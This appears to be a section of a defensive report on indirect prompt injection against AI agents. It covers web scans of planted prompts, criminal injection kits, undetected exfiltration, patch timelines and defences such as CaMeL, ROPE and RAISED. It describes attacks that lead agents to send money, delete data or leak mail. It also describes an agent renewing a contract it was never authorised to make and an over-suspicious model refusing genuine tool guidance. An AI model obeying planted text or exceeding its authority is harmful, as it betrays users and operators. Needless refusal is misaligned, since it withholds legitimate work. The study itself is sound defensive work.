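Vulnerability records mostly describe what attackers could do. To find out what people are trying, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the public web for instructions to AI systems. Their main source was 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 archive. They searched for 3,963 known phrases, reviewed the matches, and confirmed 15,387 prompts on 11,722 pages, including some from two smaller sources. In the main archive, about one page in 124,000 contained such a prompt.

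The table shows what the prompts were apparently for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the model's output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

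Many of these came from website owners who were tired of automated visitors. They still count as hostile prompts, but most could do little harm. The first row includes 157 more dangerous prompts that tried to get commands run, some of which would have deleted data. Of the 13 in the last row, nine asked only for the system prompt. (All: attempts in the wild; undetermined.)

Khodayari and colleagues then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of these prompts and asked for summaries. The models followed the hidden instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for commercial closed models and 4.2% for small open ones, rising to 8% when the small models received the page as plain text. In six trials a model recognised the hostile instruction and followed it anyway. The low rates somewhat understate how readily models follow hidden instructions, because some models failed on very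 long pages and produced no usable answer.

Google published a similar scan in April 2026 and also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. It found a small number of prompts meant to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like experiments. The number of malicious prompts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google didn't publish the starting number, however, and if such prompts were very rare in November, they were still very rare in February.

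Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew a more alarming conclusion from its own monitoring data. Its March 2026 report, *Fooling AI Agents*, describes 12 cases and says attackers are "actively" weaponizing the technique. One prompt tried to make an agent send $5,000 to the attacker. Another, on a scam page for "military glasses", tried to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Both attempts were found in the wild, and their outcomes are undetermined. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a real ad checker. Because defenders can rarely see which attacks worked, Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted. Its "critical" cases therefore include a command to delete a database, even though the command may never have reached an agent with a database.

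In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of the attackers' aims were to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. The share of destructive prompts is much higher than in the archive scan, perhaps because a security company's monitoring picks up more suspicious sites. The percentages could also come from a small sample, since they roughly match six, three and two cases out of 21.

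All these results probably leave out the best attacks. The two archive scans began by searching for known phrases, much like the list of rules that caught so few attacks in Shire and Kim's tests, so they would miss a prompt that reads like ordinary business text. The web archive also leaves out private mailboxes and most social media, so an email like the one in EchoLeak would never have appeared in it. An attacker can also keep a hostile page out of the archive by showing it only to AI agents. The scans are good evidence that crude prompts on public web pages rarely do serious harm, but they provide almost no evidence about targeted attacks by email.

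### Do criminals have easier routes?

Criminals haven't turned to AI systems as quickly as many security leaders expected. The best guess in Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* is that a criminal who can get a password with a fake login page has little reason to learn how to hijack an assistant. Google's similar explanation is that hostile prompts used to be difficult to get right and the hijacked systems often couldn't do much reliably.

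That may be changing. In August 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were building tools for these attacks. The evidence came from Proofpoint in July. Its researchers found sellers on closed criminal forums offering software that puts hostile prompts into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from around $150 a month. An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it, and Proofpoint doubts that one sample would have the intended effect. Proofpoint also ran a sample PDF through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners. None of them flagged it, which is unsurprising because the file contained no malicious program, but a company that relies on such scanners would have let it in.

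*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails containing hostile prompts, designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (attempts in the wild; undetermined). An attacker can use both methods in the same email. If he already sends a million phishing emails a month, one extra victim covers the cost of a $150 subscription.

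So easier routes probably explain much of the low count up to the middle of 2026, but they may not for much longer. This explanation also fits the web scans better than OWASP's does. If good defences were holding off many serious attacks, the scans should have found more serious attempts, at least on the web.

### Why a successful attack can go unnoticed

A detector that misses a hostile prompt raises no alert. If the detector keeps records, the prompt looks the same in them as the harmless inputs it let through. The user may still get a good answer to her question and so have no reason to complain.

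The logs of other systems look normal too, because the agent acts with its user's authority. If a stranger's email gets the office manager's assistant to fetch a contract, the file server records only that her account opened it, as it does most weeks. A flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, could have led an investigator to question the wrong person first. Until a fix in October 2026, one user could plant text that made the platform's AI features run commands under another user's name (research demonstration; undetermined).

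An attack may need no input from the user, as Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. OpenHuman, an AI assistant that connects to services such as Gmail and Slack, checked them in the background every 20 minutes by default. Instructions in an incoming message could make the assistant send emails or disclose data without showing an approval screen, because it treated background actions as already approved. Its injection detector checked only what the user typed. A second flaw let hostile text in through the descriptions of outside tools, which the detector never inspected (both: research demonstration; undetermined).

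To work out what happened, an investigator needs the text that the model read. Many logs contain only the question and the answer, or a list of the files opened, and even those may have gaps. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes summarise a file without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw that August. The original web page may no longer contain the text either. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked 4,608 prompts from visible or hidden elements of web pages and found that about a third were gone.

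A company could store everything its assistant reads. If 1,000 employees each ask 20 questions a day for 250 days a year, and the model reads 100 kilobytes of text each time, that is 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The bigger obstacle is privacy, because the log would be a second copy of the company's most sensitive emails and files, and would be worth stealing. A company might reasonably delete the log after a few months, but then it may be gone by the time anyone learns of a flaw.

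The confirmed cases are consistent with many quiet thefts going unseen. The unauthorised version of Cline appeared in a public software registry, the payment from Grok's wallet appeared on a public blockchain, and the attacker in Mexico left conversations with Claude where strangers could find them. Nobody needed a model's private logs to discover any of these, but a theft of emails from one company's assistant would leave no such public trace. The record would also look like this if no quiet thefts had happened.

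### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that an operator or a researcher could check:

| Main reason for the low count | What one should then find |
|---|---|
| Defences stop the attacks | Many serious attempts in the records of blocked inputs, and far more successes at poorly defended companies |
| People file incidents under their results | Many more cases of prompt injection when somebody rereads old records |
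| Criminals use easier routes | Few serious attempts anywhere, even at poorly defended companies |
| Nobody notices | Old successful attacks when somebody searches stored logs with a better detector |

Only the second has been properly tested, by Shifat and colleagues. The web scans provide some evidence on the first and third, but only for public pages. Companies that filter email could provide much more, because they see both the attempted attacks on many customers and those customers' defences.

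An operator can also measure how often it would notice a successful attack. It plants harmless imitations of hostile prompts in its own system and counts how many of those the model obeys are detected by staff or monitoring tools. If the model obeys 50 and staff notice 5 of them, the operator has about a 10% chance of noticing each successful attack. After 20 real ones, there would still be a 12% chance that it had noticed none (0.9^20), so a clean record would be poor evidence of safety. ICML's hidden text was an accidental test of this kind, and hundreds of reviewers did not notice that their model had obeyed it.

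### What does "no evidence of exploitation" mean?

Companies that repair a flaw often add that they have no evidence of exploitation. How reassuring this is depends on whether they looked and how likely they were to find it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has exploited a flaw. If the company searches records that would reveal exploitation 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the records would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%, and if nobody searched, it stays at 10%.

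Usually only the company that runs the service can search for signs of an attack, and it has an interest in finding nothing. Microsoft's statement on EchoLeak carries some weight because the attack ran on Microsoft's own servers and sent data out in a distinctive way that Microsoft could look for. A statement about a program that runs on customers' computers carries less weight, because the program's maker can't see those computers.

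CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. None of vuln.today's 17 records is in it, but 17 is a small sample. If attackers had exploited one such flaw in six, a list of 17 would still have a 5% chance of including no exploited flaws. CISA also adds a flaw only when users can do something about it, such as installing an update. Flaws in hosted assistants like Copilot, which the vendor repairs on its own servers, are therefore unlikely to appear in the catalogue even if attackers have used them.

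### How long do repairs take?

The known danger period runs from when somebody reports a flaw until the vendor fixes it. The table shows this period for each case from earlier sections that has usable dates. Where only the month is public, it shows the shortest and longest possible periods.

| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLeak, code interpreter | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 |
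| GitHub Copilot, approval step | 29 June 2025 | August 2025 | 33 to 63 |
| Cline, automated job | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | 39 |
| ReLeak, created files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 |
| ReLeak, images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | 123 to 183 |
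| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 |
| Copilot for Word | 6 March 2026 | No repair known | More than 146 |

The typical repair took about three months, close to the 90 days researchers commonly allow before publishing. These times reflect delays as well as the difficulty of the work. Cline's repair took 39 days mostly because nobody acted on the private report.

A repair date can also give a false sense of safety. Microsoft first changed Copilot for Word 28 days after the report, which would have put it near the top of the table, but the researcher got around the change within a week. The flaw may also have existed for months before anyone reported it. A company that keeps full logs for 90 days and learned of CoSnitch on the day of the repair could have searched its logs back only to May, five months after Varonis reported the flaw.

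Seven of these nine flaws were in Microsoft's Copilot assistants for consumers and businesses, where Microsoft could install the fix itself. Open-source software depends on volunteers to write a fix and on users to install it. About one in five entries in Shifat and colleagues' data had no fix when they collected the data.

### Who has to be told?

Breach-notification laws are one of the main ways the public learns about data thefts. They cover personal data, and they generally apply whether the data was stolen using a password or a hijacked assistant.

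Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The organisation responsible for the data must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches.) A supplier that handles data for a business customer, as Microsoft does with Microsoft 365 Copilot, must inform that customer of any breach. If the office manager's assistant leaked her mailbox, her firm would have to notify the regulator, even if the flaw was entirely the supplier's.

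In the United States, each state has its own breach notification law, and most cover only specific items, such as a name with a Social Security number or bank details. A leaked email about a customer's divorce could therefore require a report in Germany but not in many US states. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. Healthcare providers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA have at most 60 days to tell patients.

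All these deadlines run from discovery, so a leak that nobody notices triggers none of them. European regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised, and learning of a flaw in its assistant is not enough. A firm that kept no record of what its assistant read may never become certain, which gives careless firms an undeserved advantage. HIPAA is stricter, counting a breach as discovered when reasonable diligence would have revealed it. It also treats an improper disclosure as a breach unless the provider can show that the data was probably not compromised.

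When a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's systems, data breach laws put the duty to report on the hospital, because the model's developer never held the patients' data. The hospital may report the break-in without knowing that a model was involved, so the case would be missing from any count of AI incidents. If an agent leaks an acquisition plan or pays a false invoice and no personal data is involved, these laws don't require the firm to tell anyone.

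## What limits the damage once the detector has failed?

A duty to report a breach starts only after the data has gone, so to prevent the loss, an operator has to plan for the hostile prompts that its detector will miss. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 list advises assuming that the model will at some point follow hostile instructions, and limiting what it can do and where its output can go. David C wrote much the same for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, adding that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

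He also suggests judging that risk by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The worst the attacker could do with those tools is the worst a hostile prompt can do.

David C wants the limits to sit in ordinary software, outside the model, like the discount cap in the shop's checkout.

### Which link does each measure break?

After a miss, the model still has to obey the hostile prompt, reach something valuable and do something harmful with it. Each of these measures breaks the chain at a different point:

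| Measure | What it does after a miss | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | Puts data and tools that the task doesn't need out of reach | Misuse of the remaining permissions |
| Keeping untrusted text away from private data | Gives the model that reads a stranger's text nothing worth stealing | False answers |
| Blocking outward channels | Leaves stolen data with nowhere to go | Damage inside the system |
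| A sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) | Keeps a harmful program away from other files and networks | Damage inside the sandbox |
| Approval by a person | Gives somebody a chance to refuse | Approvals that nobody thinks about |
| Records and backups | Let staff find the damage and undo it | Disclosure, which nobody can undo |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, illustrates the first measure with a case without an attacker. An agent that pays invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a contract. If its permissions covered only approved invoices, the renewal would fail, even if a hostile prompt had led the agent to attempt it.

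David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant that had opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, which in most companies is nothing. This gets rid of the confused deputy problem. But much of a mail assistant's work involves strangers' emails, so the rule would prevent it from doing most of that work.

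Sandboxes can leak, as Copilot's code interpreter did. Recovery also takes more than switching the agent off. OpenAI says that stopping a task may not cancel the access tokens it has already obtained, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. At Cline, an old token still worked after the company removed the vulnerable job.

### A mail assistant before and after it loses its way out

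The office manager's assistant reads her whole mailbox, including messages from strangers, and can send mail from her account. Suppose a hostile email passes the detector and the model follows its instructions.

Now suppose her firm has already blocked every way for data to get out. The assistant can't send messages or make web requests, and its answers can't contain outside images or links. It saves its replies as drafts for her to send.

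| Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives her contracts | Possible without her noticing | Only if she sends a draft that contains them |
| Colleagues receive a scam from her account | Possible | Only if she sends the draft |
| Messages disappear | Possible | Possible, if the assistant can still delete |
| A summary gives the wrong bank account for a supplier | Possible | Possible |
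| A false note stays in the assistant's memory | Possible | Possible |

The change largely deals with the first two harms, including the kind of theft that EchoLeak made possible, but does nothing about the other three. The wrong bank account may be the most expensive of those three, because she could pay a $40,000 invoice to a criminal herself, without the assistant making a tool call.

Those three problems need separate fixes. The mail server could keep deleted messages for 30 days, and the payment software could compare account numbers with the supplier's record. The assistant could be blocked from saving memories while it is reading outside mail.

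The extra safety takes time. If the assistant used to send 30 routine replies a day and its user now spends 20 seconds checking each one, she loses ten minutes a day, or about 42 hours a year. That is well worth it for the firm in the earlier cost example, which could expect to lose over $30,000 a year, but it would not be for someone whose mailbox contains only newsletters.

### Meta's Rule of Two

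Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this sort of choice into a general rule for designers. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A**: it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B**: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

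An agent that needs all three shouldn't work on its own. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions, or the designers need another reliable way to check them.

The Rule of Two draws on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more. B includes access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and C includes making changes as well as sending messages. An agent that could delete a company's records after reading a stranger's email would break the rule, even if it had no way to send data out.

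Designers can choose which property to give up. In Meta's main example, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. To restrict C, it could send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft, as the office manager's assistant now does. An agent can also switch which property it lacks partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outward connection before it opens any internal files.

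The rule is easy to apply and works however clever the hostile text is, but designers have to classify the properties correctly, which is harder than it looks. Text from a trusted sender isn't always trustworthy, as Måløy's Word attack showed. Cline's issue-reading job could read only public code and held no publishing tokens, so it arguably had only A and C and might have passed the rule. An assistant with a memory can also carry hostile text into a later session that seems to have no untrusted input.

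Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in the agent's response, which it considers a lower-consequence outcome. That seems fair when the agent is recommending restaurants, but not when it is giving medical advice.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a different approach, CaMeL, in which the agent keeps all its abilities but untrusted text can't choose which ones it uses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design, which builds on an idea Willison proposed in 2023.

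Suppose the office manager asks for a summary of a supplier's latest invoice to go to her colleague Anna.

1. A planning model sees her request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program: find the invoice, summarise it, send the summary to Anna.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the invoice. The planning model never sees it.
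3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends anything, it checks the firm's policies, such as a ban on sending private data to people with no right to see it.

If the invoice contains an instruction to forward her contracts to a stranger, the second model may well follow it, but it can only write text. The program has no step that sends contracts to a stranger, and nothing in the invoice can add one.

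The policies in step 4 guard against a different problem. If she had asked the assistant to reply to the address on the invoice, the plan would include sending mail there, and the attacker could supply the address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that in the original tests CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Their own tests, published in October 2026, used five models and a harder setting, in which one agent assigns work to several others. They left out the policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. They ran each model on 949 test cases containing hostile text. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

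Models varied widely around this average. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because an attacker who adapts might do better than the benchmark's attacks. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to design CaMeL, although the study's main finding is a weakness in it.

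That weakness accounts for every attack that still succeeded. One agent included outside text in its request to another, and the second agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user. In a demonstration with invented data, this made a system email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though CaMeL protected each agent individually (research demonstration; undetermined). A revised version keeps outside data separate from instructions when agents pass them to each other, and stopped every attack in the benchmark.

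### How much usefulness do these designs cost?

Critics object that such restrictions remove what makes agents useful, and the measurements partly support them. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before it saw any data, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one.

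Some tasks are almost impossible to plan in advance. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 defences, including its own, on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email. CaMeL's planner never reads the email, so it can't include those steps in its plan. CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks. This result may exaggerate the problem, because Ma and colleagues were testing a rival to their own design and none of their models was as strong as GPT-5.5.

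The ROPE design lets the agent read everything and change its plan as it goes. Before the task starts, a model that is given only trusted information, mainly the user's request, decides which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as a payee or a recipient. Ordinary software then blocks any action that uses a sensitive value from another source. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 49.6% to 0.3%, while the share of tasks completed fell by about a fifth, from 46.7% to 36.7%.

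One of the lost tasks shows why some loss is hard to avoid. A user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, and it could not distinguish a genuine account number from a planted one. A saved list of the user's regular payees would help, but someone would have to set it up.

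CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan has to allow for every pop-up and missing button. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to this setting, using plans with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for ordinary tool tasks. The paper reports that the adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked, and 28% on the first attempt. A real user would need a way to tell which of the five attempts had worked.

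An attacker can still mislead the model that looks at the screen. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to a website the attacker chose (research demonstration; undetermined). Closing cookie notices was already part of the plan, so the attacker didn't need to add a step.

### RAISED: training the model to resist

The designs above limit the damage if a model obeys hostile text. Developers can also train the model to obey such text less often, which lowers the obedience rate in the expected-harm formula.

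Earlier training of this kind could make models too suspicious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked to change a password. It stopped to ask the user for a verification code that its own tools could provide. It had learned to distrust instructions in tool results, including genuine ones it needed to finish the task.

RAISED, which they published in October 2026, tries to avoid this by using the model's own normal behaviour as the target. The original model generates small tasks that use tools, including some that it can finish only by following genuine guidance in a tool's result. It solves them, then writes hostile text to insert into the results. A copy of the model is then trained on the same tasks, with and without the hostile text, to respond both times as the original did without it.

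The table shows results for Gemma, a small open model from Google, on AgentDojo. This is a standard benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. PromptGuard 2 is a filter from Meta that checks tool results, and SecAlign++ is an earlier training method.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
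| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

The filter cut successful attacks by more than half, and it did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. Under attack, however, the agent completed far fewer tasks with the filter than with no defence, probably because blocking a tool result also removes the genuine information in it.

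On the open-ended AgentDyn tasks, RAISED reduced the attack success rate on Gemma from 53.4% to 1.6%, while the filter reduced it to 37.9%. RAISED also lowered the rate on both of the other models that Dhouib and colleagues tried. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, already resisted most attacks. On AgentDojo, marking outside text as untrusted protected it as well as RAISED did, with 0.9% of attacks succeeding under either defense. The same marking made Gemma slightly worse, so an operator can't assume that a simple defense that works on one model will work on another.

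All these results are for fixed attacks. Dhouib and colleagues also tried a program that adapts its attacks to the model, but for most combinations of model and defence it never had a first success to learn from. They don't count this as evidence of safety. A firm that rents a closed model can't apply RAISED itself, because the method changes the model's internal settings. Dhouib and colleagues present RAISED as something to use alongside access controls and sandboxes.

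### Do people read approval requests?

Approval works badly when requests come too often. Suppose the office manager approves 40 actions every working day, and one in 5,000 comes from a hostile prompt. By the time she meets the first one, after about six months, she will have clicked "yes" thousands of times with no ill effect. Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, but it gives no figures for how often this happens.

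Fewer and clearer requests should help. If the software asked only before messaging somebody new, she might see two requests a day. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the data or system involved and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. She might approve "Use email?" without much thought but would probably stop at a request to send 14 contracts to an address she had never written to. The agent must also be unable to change the approval settings, which GitHub Copilot could once do.

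OpenAI notes that even if a check blocks an outgoing message, the agent has already read the sensitive records and could leak them by another permitted route. It also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. An employee tired of approval screens might paste the company's mail into a personal chatbot account, where none of the firm's safeguards apply.

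### Safe actions, false answers

Designs that control actions don't guarantee that a summary is true. In the CaMeL example, the model that reads the invoice also writes the summary, so hostile text could make it leave out a late-payment penalty. The interpreter would then carry out every step correctly and send Anna a false summary.

Ma and colleagues found the same gap in ROPE when they examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against it in their main tests. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, which recommended a hotel the attacker wanted to promote. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate destination, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the last seven, the user had let outside text decide a sensitive value.

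Tighter permissions can't stop hostile text from distorting a summary, because the user asked for the summary. Training like RAISED may help, since a model that ignores the hostile text will write a more faithful summary, though the RAISED tests mainly measured harmful actions. For a few critical facts, such as account numbers, ordinary software can take the value from a trusted record instead of the model. Nobody has a similar fix for a summary that is accurate but one-sided.

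### Why keep a detector?

The expected-harm formula suggests that even an imperfect detector is worth having alongside these other measures. In the earlier example, the detector missed 5 of 100 hostile inputs a month, which led to an expected 0.25 harmful events. Without the detector, all 100 inputs would reach the model. The expected number of harmful events would then be 5 a month, or 20 times as many, assuming the same obedience rate and later safeguards.

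The gain is largest against people who send the same crude text to everyone, and the web scans found mostly crude text. It is smaller against a patient attacker, who can keep rewording his message until it passes. But attackers usually have to refine their method, David C writes, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack in its early stages. A detector's flags can do the same. If it flags 30 strange emails to one accountant in a week, the security team knows whom to warn and what to look for in her older mail.

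Unlike limits on the model's actions, detectors can also help prevent false answers. If a detector keeps a hostile web page out of the model's context, the page can't distort the model's summary.

False alarms are still a serious problem. In Ma and colleagues' tests, two filters kept attack success rates low, but agents using them completed at most about 15% of their tasks, even when not under attack. Agents were much more useful with PromptGuard 2, but over 46% of attacks still succeeded with one model.

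Part of this problem comes from blocking everything the detector flags. The application could still summarise a flagged email but switch off the assistant's tools and memory for the rest of the session. A false alarm would then slightly inconvenience the office manager, but she wouldn't lose a message she needed. The operator could therefore set a lower threshold, and the detector would miss fewer attacks.
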